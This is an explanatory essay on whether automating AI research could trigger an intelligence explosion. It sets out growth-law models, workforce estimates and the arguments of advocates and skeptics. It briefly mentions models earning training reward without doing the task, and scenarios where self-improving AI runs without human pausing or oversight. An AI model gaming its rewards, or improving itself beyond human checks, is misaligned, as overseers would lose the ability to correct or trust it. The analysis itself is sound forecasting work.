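# Intelligence explosion and fully automated intellectual labour: what self-improving AI would need to outgrow human engineering

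## What an intelligence explosion is and what human engineers do now

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems, fast enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities. Some economists use a stricter definition, including Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who require in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Singular growth is a better name for that, because AI progress could speed up enormously without it.

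The question is now practical because AI companies use their own models in AI R&D, the research and engineering work on data, training methods, experiments, code and evaluation that produces new AI systems. AI already writes most of those companies' code, but thousands of people still decide what to build, check the output and step in when something breaks. An intelligence explosion would require AI to take over enough of their work that each improvement speeds up the next without more hiring.

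### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The statistician I. J. Good was writing about the idea by 1959. In the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Good's remark that a good enough machine could go to work designing an even better one. Later writers mostly cite the fuller version that Good (1965) gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In steps, it runs:

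1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good left the fourth step unstated in the famous passage. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats it as implicit, and Good's abstract supports that reading, since he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. Good also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). Many retellings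 omit that condition.

Steps 1 to 3 establish only that a machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be or how long that would take. An explosion requires the further premise that a machine able to design better machines will do so at a rising rate, and the passage contains no argument for that.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined this gap in *The Singularity* by restating the argument as a formal induction. He found that it rests on what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought this thesis was the most promising target for opponents. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain in intelligence in one generation is followed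 by 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. At that rate, even an endless series of improvements would raise intelligence only about 21% above its starting point.

Even the proportionality thesis does not by itself make the growth rate rise. If every machine is 10% more capable than its designer and every design takes a year, capability grows by a steady 10% a year. To get faster growth, Chalmers separately assumes that these machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain and so finish each design sooner.

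The percentages are also a problem because they depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Recent models mostly avoid this problem by replacing intelligence with something researchers can count, such as the computing power a system needs to reach a given result.

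### How people make a frontier model

At a company that builds frontier models (the most capable models of their time), "designing machines" is a series of different jobs, and AI may be much better at some of them than at others.

The work starts with choosing research questions. Senior researchers decide which ideas get computing power, such as a new network architecture or a different way of rewarding a model during training. No company can test everything, so they have to choose with little evidence. Researchers value colleagues whose choices tend to succeed, and call this judgment "taste".

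Other teams work on data. They gather text, code and images, remove junk and duplicates, and decide how much of each kind to include. They hire programmers, doctors and mathematicians to write example answers. They also build training environments, which are sets of tasks that a model attempts, with a program checking the results. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of fast, checkable feedback.

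Researchers then run experiments. They train small models that differ in one respect, compare them, and try to predict from the results what will happen at full size. These experiments use most of the computing power devoted to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 R&D computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments, meaning training that never fed directly into a released product.

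The company commits to one recipe and a very large number of chips for the final training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data, and replace hardware that fails. If the run goes wrong, someone has to decide whether to carry on or go back to a saved copy and lose the training done since. Mistakes are expensive, which is one reason people make these decisions.

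The result can predict text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, staff train it further on good example answers, on ratings of its own answers and on tasks with checkable results. They decide what behaviour to reward and look for ways the model gets the reward without doing the task. Evaluation teams then measure what the model can do, test it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and report to the managers who decide on release. Their findings shape the research questions for the next model, so the loop in Good's argument already exists, with people at every stage.

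AI is changing what human engineers do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. An agent's hour is not equivalent to an hour of skilled human work, so the ratio is weak evidence about who contributes more. Human attention is now scarce. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so employees have turned to "meta-work", which means monitoring the agents and building tools that show what they are doing. Junior technical jobs make up a smaller share of hiring than before, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment. This is one company's study of itself, but Anthropic is probably as far along as any employer in using AI, and its employees are still there, with their work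 shifting toward choosing what to do and checking the results.

Their number has grown very fast. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, including sales staff and lawyers, on 30 September 2026, according to the company's registration filing, cited in EconoTimes's *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In 2025 the research group Epoch AI noted in its *New AI Companies Data Hub* that OpenAI and Anthropic had grown from small startups to companies with thousands of full-time staff, but were still well behind Google DeepMind. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, but point out that outsiders can't tell how many of them are researchers.

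Hiring seems to have kept up that pace in 2026. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that Anthropic's employees have a median tenure of roughly nine months. If nobody had left, the staff would have doubled in nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold in a year. Departures would make the growth somewhat lower.

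*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's cost at about $107,000 per worker a month, which gives it a reason to want cheaper researchers. The hiring also makes AI's recent rapid progress harder to interpret, because the human effort behind it was at least doubling each year. An intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth in human effort.

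### Help, replacement, full automation and acceleration

AI "improving itself" can mean at least four things: AI helps researchers, AI could replace them at equal cost, AI has taken over all the work, or AI progress keeps speeding up on its own. The usual term, recursive self-improvement, does not distinguish between these, so a company that announces it could mean almost any of them. Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. Cunningham and colleagues report that Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

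AI that assists researchers makes them faster but doesn't replace them. Better chips have long powered better chip-design tools without making chip designers unnecessary. A model might write all the code for an experiment but be unable to judge which experiment is worth running. It might also be able to do the whole job, but only with so much computing power that a person would be cheaper.

Cunningham and colleagues define automatability as the situation in which AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. The definition concerns what AI can do and what it costs, so companies might still keep their researchers because new ways of working spread slowly or a regulator requires human sign-off. Full automation of AI R&D arrives only when AI does every task and the work needs no human labour.

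Full automation still does not guarantee that progress speeds up. If a company replaced all its researchers with the same number of equally capable AI systems, its progress would at first continue at the same pace. The systems would then improve, adding to the research effort, while the remaining improvements would get harder to find. If the difficulty grew faster than the effort, progress would slow down even with no humans involved. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good's "unquestionably", and add that a shortage of another input, such as computing power, could also limit the feedback loop.

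Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour and computing hardware stay constant. It could in principle begin before full automation, with a fixed human staff using rapidly improving tools.

Acceleration at one moment also does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and they warn of "growth spurts" that run into a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs a model already achieves half of the chips' theoretical maximum performance, even a perfect AI programmer could only double its efficiency, and further gains would have to come from something other than that code.

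### Software loops and hardware loops

AI can contribute to better AI through software advances and hardware advances, which happen at very different speeds. Software advances are improvements in algorithms, data, code and research processes. Hardware advances give researchers more or better chips.

Some early versions of the argument relied on faster hardware. Chalmers traces the "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's short 1996 statement of it. In this argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once AI systems do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The series adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite level.

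Manufacturing limits how quickly AI could improve its own hardware. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for someone to build the plant, install the machines and make the chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that these manufacturing and construction cycles take years. Software improvements can be used much sooner. If engineers find a way to run a model with half the computing power, the company can almost immediately run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns and set the extra copies to research.

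For that reason, most of the current debate is about an intelligence explosion driven by software, meaning better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips. The hardware route still matters, because AI already helps to design chips and better models bring in revenue that pays for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues think this commercial loop is clearly already running inside AI companies, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software one.

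### The growth law

The economist Charles Jones proposed a simple equation for the growth of technology in 1995, and most recent models of automated AI research start from it. With constants left out, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality, the amount of AI capability that a given amount of computing power yields. One way to measure it is by how much computing power it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Cunningham and colleagues say that this amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by that measure. E is effective research labour, human or artificial. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves.

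The exponent λ governs how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they get in each other's way or duplicate work, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β governs how quickly ideas get harder to find, the fishing-out effect. Dividing both sides by A makes the contest between them easier to see:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

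More research labour raises the growth rate of A, but the rate falls as A increases. With a fixed human staff, E stays constant while A rises, so growth slows whenever β is above zero, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the last. Only continued hiring can prevent this, and the amount needed depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. At λ = 1 and β = 2, r is 0.5, and the company must quadruple its research staff with every doubling of A to keep the growth rate constant.

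Now let AI supply all the labour. Chan and colleagues give two reasons why E might then grow in proportion to A. If software improvements make finished models cheaper to run, the same chips run proportionally more automated researchers. If the improvements make training more efficient, the same chips produce a more capable researcher instead. In that case one has to assume that capability translates into effective researchers one for one, and they call the assumption potentially questionable. Granting it, E = kA for some constant k, and with c = k^λ the law becomes

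growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Whether research speeds up or slows down depends only on which exponent is larger. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| λ and β | r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings (months) | Time for a 32-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
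| λ = 1, β = 2 | 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| λ = β | 1 | as long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 2 | about 71% as long as the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |

At β = 2, A grows by the same absolute amount every year after full automation, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. A fixed human staff would slow down more, with each doubling taking four times as long as the last. When the exponents are equal, growth in the effective number of researchers offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and growth stays exponential. At β = 0.5, ideas still get harder to find, and a fixed human staff would still slow down, with each doubling taking about 1.4 times as long as the last. Automated researchers speed up because their effective number grows faster than the difficulty does.

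Good's hidden premise is therefore that λ > β, or r > 1. (Ord uses r for the growth exponent, 1+λ−β, but the threshold is the same.) The premise concerns measurable quantities and could be false. The central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite are above 1, with wide uncertainty.

Taken literally, the last row of the table implies singular growth, in which A doubles infinitely many times in about 41 months, the sum of the shrinking doubling times. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues call it impossible, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited. The equation is useful, if at all, for the period before such limits take effect.

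Ord observes that when A measures efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their quality stays the same, and that a real process could do better by making them smarter too. The model may also overstate the feedback, because E = kA assumes that AI does all of the research. If people and AI systems were perfect substitutes and their labour added up, a fixed human staff would dilute the feedback, and progress would accelerate only once AI supplied more than 1/r of the total effective labour, which is half when r = 2. But they may not be perfect substitutes, and if humans still have to do some necessary task, that task could limit progress however many automated researchers there are.

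## The case that automated research would outrun human limits

People who expect AI research to cross the threshold of r = 1 have made two different arguments for it. The older one starts from evolution and the design of minds, and the newer one starts from a count of how many automated researchers a company could run on its chips. Current forecasts mostly depend on the newer argument, but the older one explains why people thought a machine's progress might look so unlike human progress.

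### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats Good's argument as a question about how large the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" are. An AI can use its thinking to get more chips or to improve its own algorithms, and either gives it more or better thinking to use in the next round.

Yudkowsky describes the possible answers using k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If the AI equivalent of k is below 1, the easy discoveries run out, and millions of machine geniuses achieve little more than one would. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole world economy, perhaps until it doubles in size every few months, but no single system gets far ahead of the rest. If it is far above 1, and the returns arrive quickly,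 an AI rewrites its own software and passes human ability before anyone could finish a new chip factory. Yudkowsky expected this last outcome, and thought reaching superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years.

The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out immediately, the same average would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky argues that an AI should likewise prefer an investment that returns 0.1% an hour to one that returns 100-fold in a year, because the hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year. He therefore expected an AI to work on its own code first and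 leave chip factories for later.

His main evidence that k could be large is human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so there is no sign that each improvement in the brain was much harder to get than the last. Natural selection made this steady progress through random mutation, without foresight and with methods that hardly changed. A self-improving AI would use each gain in ability to search for the next, so he reasons that its progress should accelerate. He adds that human brains are probably far from the best possible design, because they are badly suited to much of what people now use them for, such as programming computers.

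The evolutionary evidence is weak by itself. Yudkowsky concedes that it is hard to quantify, that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, and that evolving a mind and engineering one almost certainly get harder at different rates. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, since nobody exists to study the planets where intelligence never evolved. At most, the fossil record counts against the idea that intelligence always runs into steep diminishing returns. It doesn't provide a value for k, and Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

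His point about where an explosion could start has held up better. Good assumed a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, and Yudkowsky thinks this is much more than the argument needs. He argues that if an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies, could not build something better than itself, people could not either. He guessed that considerably less would be enough, and that the system might, for example, be very good at computer science but poor at persuading people. Later versions of the case start from such a machine, one that matches human experts at AI research and perhaps at little else.

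### From one automated researcher to many

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Eth and Davidson consider a workforce of AI systems instead of Yudkowsky's self-rewriting mind. Their argument begins when AI systems can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They call these systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". They then assume that the company gets no more chips. They don't expect this to happen, but assume it to isolate what software improvements could do alone.

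These researchers would be numerous from the start, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated that in early 2025 the chips that trained a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. A company with 100 times the computing power would normally train a model ten times larger on ten times as much data. Each copy would then need ten times as much computing power to run, but with 100 times as much available, the company could run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

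For comparison, Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps a few hundred thousand people worldwide do any kind of AI software research, and most of them do not work on the most capable systems. Automated researchers could also work day and night. One that had worked out a research plan could make copies of itself that already understood it. A company could move them all to a promising topic at once, whereas human specialists need time to retrain. Eth and Davidson also expect that by the time AI matches experts at the hardest parts of the job, it will be far better than them at most of the rest.

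They raise one serious problem with the head count. The first systems to match experts may need huge amounts of computing power to do so, perhaps thousands of seconds of machine thinking for each second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. They reply that the computing power needed to run AI falls so quickly that this phase would be short. But they estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, and at that rate a thousandfold gap would take five years to close. The phase would therefore be short only if progress had already sped up by then, which they expect.

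They guess that with so much more labour, efficiency might double every month or two. Progress would speed up suddenly, but it could still slow down afterwards. They illustrate the threshold at r = 1 with a toy model in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make it possible to run two researchers on the same chips. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting shorter, and even an endless series of them would take only eight months in total.

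If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress fizzles. Eth and Davidson judge from past growth in research staff and efficiency that r is probably above 1, though they lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed stock of chips.

In a footnote, they give a 30% to 60% chance that a software-driven intelligence explosion would follow if hardware stayed constant and society did not intervene. They think some kind of intelligence explosion is more likely in practice, since companies would keep buying chips. They also point out that progress could be dramatic before it fizzled. If the first doubling of software took a month and r were 0.7, AI would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the progress from software and hardware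 together in 2025.

### Twenty million researchers

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published a newer estimate of the automated workforce. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone, they estimate, has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues use that as the equivalent of one researcher's working day. The rest is division:

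10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That equals the research labour of 20 million people. If the estimate of tokens needed for a day's work is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the figure is between 2 million and 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated about 7 million in October 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day of human work. At the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, a day's work is 240,000 tokens. On software tasks that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has timed people doing, it is between 800,000 and 8 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain instead gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's estimate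 of 7 million covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace that many employees.

Chan and colleagues' figure is likewise conditional. It assumes that AI reaches expert level at AI R&D and that an expert-level system needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If it needed a thousand times more, the 20 million would shrink to 20,000, which still exceeds any frontier company's research staff, but by a much smaller margin. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's computing power for running models, which now serves its customers. Setting aside a tenth of it for research would provide 2 million automated researchers.

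The other major assumption is that extra copies of a model contribute as much as extra people would. Twenty million copies of one model have had the same training, so many of them may come up with the same idea. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested the usual growth equations only against growth of a few percent a year, so the equations may fail for so much labour. They also note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. This could make an explosion more likely if better software produced smarter researchers as well as more of them.

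On this estimate, expert-level AI would probably bring far more research labour than any company employs now. How much this would speed up progress is a separate question. Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. They think progress would probably slow dramatically, and suggest that adding labour could matter a lot too. The inference is reasonable, but losing nine out of ten researchers could slow progress much more than a tenfold increase would speed it up.

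The workforce would also keep growing. Chan and colleagues expect efficiency gains at the current pace to multiply it 100-fold over months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They cite evidence that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If all of that fall came from better software, a 100-fold expansion would take between eight months and just over two years. Some of it came from better hardware, so the expansion would take longer.

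The paper's 22 authors are an unusually broad group. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Others are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as economists, philosophers and policy researchers such as Anton Korinek, Hilary Greaves and Samuel Hammond.

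They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that the evidence so far is consistent with a software-driven intelligence explosion. They think governments should find out how far the automation has gone, develop ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects. They do not estimate how likely an explosion is, and they write that productivity gains are not yet large enough to trigger one. Eth and Davidson are among the authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their argument. Four of the authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, which sell AI systems.

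### How large and how fast

Davidson took up the question of size in August 2025, in a paper with a co-author, Houlden, for the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models AI progress from the day a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour. Computing power stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess the legal risks. Three quantities largely determine what happens next:

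| Quantity | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Researchers' guesses and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past progress in image recognition, with adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 factors of ten | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses |

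The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 times because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. In Forethought's economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times faster, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times faster, or about 15 times faster together. Five AI researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would speed up by 2 to 20 times. The paper's median estimate for software is lower than the model's, at 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

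Suppose the 20 million automated researchers replaced 5,000 people and worked at human speed. Under the same economic model, this 4,000-fold increase in researchers would make software progress only about 12 times faster.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits by starting from the human brain. They estimate that training the first fully automated researchers would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession, so matching the brain's efficiency would gain about four factors of ten. They then list ways to do better than the brain, such as more data, better teaching material and direct communication between copies, and guess how much each would add. They estimate that software and hardware improvements have together added about one factor of ten a year recently, so the range in the table corresponds to 6 to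 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. In about 40% of runs, more than three years of progress happened in just four months, and in about 10%, more than ten years did. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either far more room for improvement than they expect or a major change in how AI works. These timescales are much longer than the days or seconds that Yudkowsky allowed for.

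The 60% is the chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one, which could happen without a self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone would have to improve at six times its old pace for a year to produce three years of progress. Their median initial speed-up is already eight, which would bring four years of progress in a year if the pace merely held steady. The three-year result therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up. For ten years of progress in one, software progress has to average 20 times its old pace. In most cases it must keep accelerating to reach that average, and the limits must be at least ten orders of magnitude away.

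When Davidson posted the paper online, one reader objected that it was far more elaborate than the evidence for its inputs could justify. One input is a guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning might be worth a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why it shouldn't be 300 or 3 million, and worried that a formal model with a random simulation would lead people to overestimate how much anyone knows.

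Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. An explicit model also lets other people use their own numbers. But he agreed that the estimates of the limits were especially speculative, since they came from asking people to guess, and that the true uncertainty was wider than the simulation assumed. The paper already warned that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted", and he added further caveats. In reply to someone else, he reran the model allowing up to 16 factors of ten beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed.

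The objection is strong against the ten-year figure, which depends on limits nobody has measured. The three-year figure is less sensitive to those limits but depends on the initial speed-up, and much of the evidence for that is researchers' guesses about a situation none of them has seen. It seems fair to treat both percentages as careful statements of what two informed people believed in 2025. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter.

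### What would have to be true

A one-time jump in the speed of research needs less than a lasting acceleration does. For the full case to hold, all of these would have to be true:

- AI can do every task of AI R&D as well as a good human researcher, or so nearly every task that people doing the rest do not hold up the work.
- Such systems are cheap enough to run that the chips a company can spare for research supply much more labour than its staff do.
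- Additional copies mostly do new work and do not duplicate what other copies are doing.
- Returns to research effort stay above 1 through many doublings of software quality. Otherwise progress jumps when AI takes over and then slows down.
- Researchers can go on finding improvements without more computing power for experiments, and AI systems can produce the data they need.
- Experiments and training runs get shorter as research speeds up.
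- The limits of software are far above the level of the first fully automated researchers.
- AI systems that get better at AI research also get better at other intellectual work. If they don't, the explosion stays inside AI companies.
- Companies and governments let the process run at full speed.

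## The case that people and institutions will keep setting the pace

Skeptics of an intelligence explosion object to different parts of the case for one, and several expect very fast progress anyway. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are usually made together: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Most critics accept much of the direction of these claims but dispute the speed.

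### Many small innovations or one system

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky defended a claim he called "FOOM". *The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* later collected the exchange, and *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes its definition of FOOM, in which one system becomes far smarter than anything around it within weeks or hours and can soon deliver advances that would take humans decades.

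Hanson accepted that growth could become much faster, but he rejected the idea that a single system could achieve this alone while everyone else stood still. The human economy began growing much faster when farming replaced foraging, and again with industry. Hanson reckoned that a third jump of similar size would make the world economy double every week to every month, and he thought software copies of human brains might cause it.

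Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from very many small improvements, and that no firm makes more than a tiny share of them. A chipmaker uses machines, software and trained staff that thousands of other organisations have helped to improve. Its own advances spread through sales, imitation and people changing jobs. Hanson expected intelligence to work the same way, because he thought a capable mind was mostly a huge stock of specific knowledge and skills. A team with a brilliant general design would still have to get most of that stock from other people, and would do better by trading with them than by working alone.

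Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext and on-screen editing in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted the team to keep using its tools to build better ones. The laboratory never pulled away from the rest of the computer industry, which adopted and developed its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that this was barely recursive, because a better text editor saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve the brain that has to think of the next editor.

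Advocates of FOOM have to reject Hanson's premise that a system depends on the wider economy for its improvements. That was hard in 2008, when people imagined a small team with one clever program. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million automated researchers makes it easier, because a company with that much labour might produce more small innovations than the rest of the field combined. The AI copies could also share their results immediately. The process Hanson described could then happen inside one company's data centres.

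Events since 2008 partly support each of them. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much as Hanson expected, but the method they use to learn from it is general. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, makes this point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

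### Improvement without a self

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that most studies of superintelligence wrongly pictured a single mind pursuing goals. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) replaces the single self-improving system with a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded job such as translating a text or diagnosing a disease.

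AI development is also made up of jobs, so it can become a set of services too. One might generate training data while another tests new network designs. In a 2018 talk at the conference EA Global, Drexler described a loop in which developers build each better algorithm or learning technique into the services they use for their own research. Those services help them find the next improvement sooner, and the range of jobs that services can do keeps widening. Nothing in this loop rewrites itself or tries to become smarter. Drexler called it a technology base "being advanced at AI speed" and thought the process had already started.

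Drexler's model allows for an intelligence explosion. Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary with the same title as Drexler's report, concludes that AI services could automate AI R&D and produce an explosion before anyone builds a unified agent. But in Drexler's model, people still decide which services to build, connect and release, and those decisions take time.

Advocates doubt that companies would keep people in that position. If staff need a week to fit a set of services together and an agent can do it in an hour, a company that insists on using staff will fall behind. The industry has partly moved away from Drexler's picture by giving general-purpose models many different jobs. But a model still improves its successor mainly in the way he described, by writing code and training data for a separate training run.

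Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is that supposedly improves. When a model learns to code better by practising on checkable tasks, the model improves, but the loop also includes the tasks, the checking program and the people who chose them. To remove the people, a company needs automatic signals that do each part of their job as well as they do. Salvaggio doubts that a model can produce such signals for every part.

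Salvaggio also thinks that a closed loop will run short of variety, because its agents are usually copies with the same training. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and repeats the sound until it becomes a howl.

Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from mid-2026. Researchers took the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had AI agents design and run their own studies of those questions. The human researchers graded the results. The agents could set up the experiments but did badly at nearly everything else, ignoring feedback and persisting with approaches that had plainly failed.

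Patel replies that AI research has plenty of automatic signals, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work is defining a measure that a system can't game. Patel answers that learning methods are general, so a real advance shows up on many measures at once. That is a good reason to think AI systems could recognise a better model once they had built it, but a weaker reason to think they would know when to abandon a line of research, which was where the agents failed.

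### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the hypothesis that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and argues that its growth assumptions lack support. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs unusually good evidence, and that its leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not provided it. Thorstad also gives reasons to expect slower growth, including physical limits, bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

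Bostrom's argument, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, shows how much can depend on one assumption. It starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by how skilful it is. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom considers a case in which constant human effort doubles a system's intelligence I every 18 months:

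1. Steady doubling means that dI/dt = cI, with c = ln 2 / 18 per month.
2. Effort is constant, so recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/I.
3. Now let the system do the work, so that effort rises in proportion to I. The equation becomes dI/dt = cI².
4. Starting from I = 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − ct), which reaches infinity when t = 1/c, or after about 26 months.

The resulting singular growth comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. In the growth law introduced earlier, constant effort gives steady exponential growth only if β = 0, meaning that improvements never get harder to find.

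Bostrom justified the 18-month figure with past rates of progress in hardware and software. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper gives the objection that computing power grew at about that rate but intelligence did not. Over fifty years, hardware improved exponentially but machines' abilities improved much less, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.
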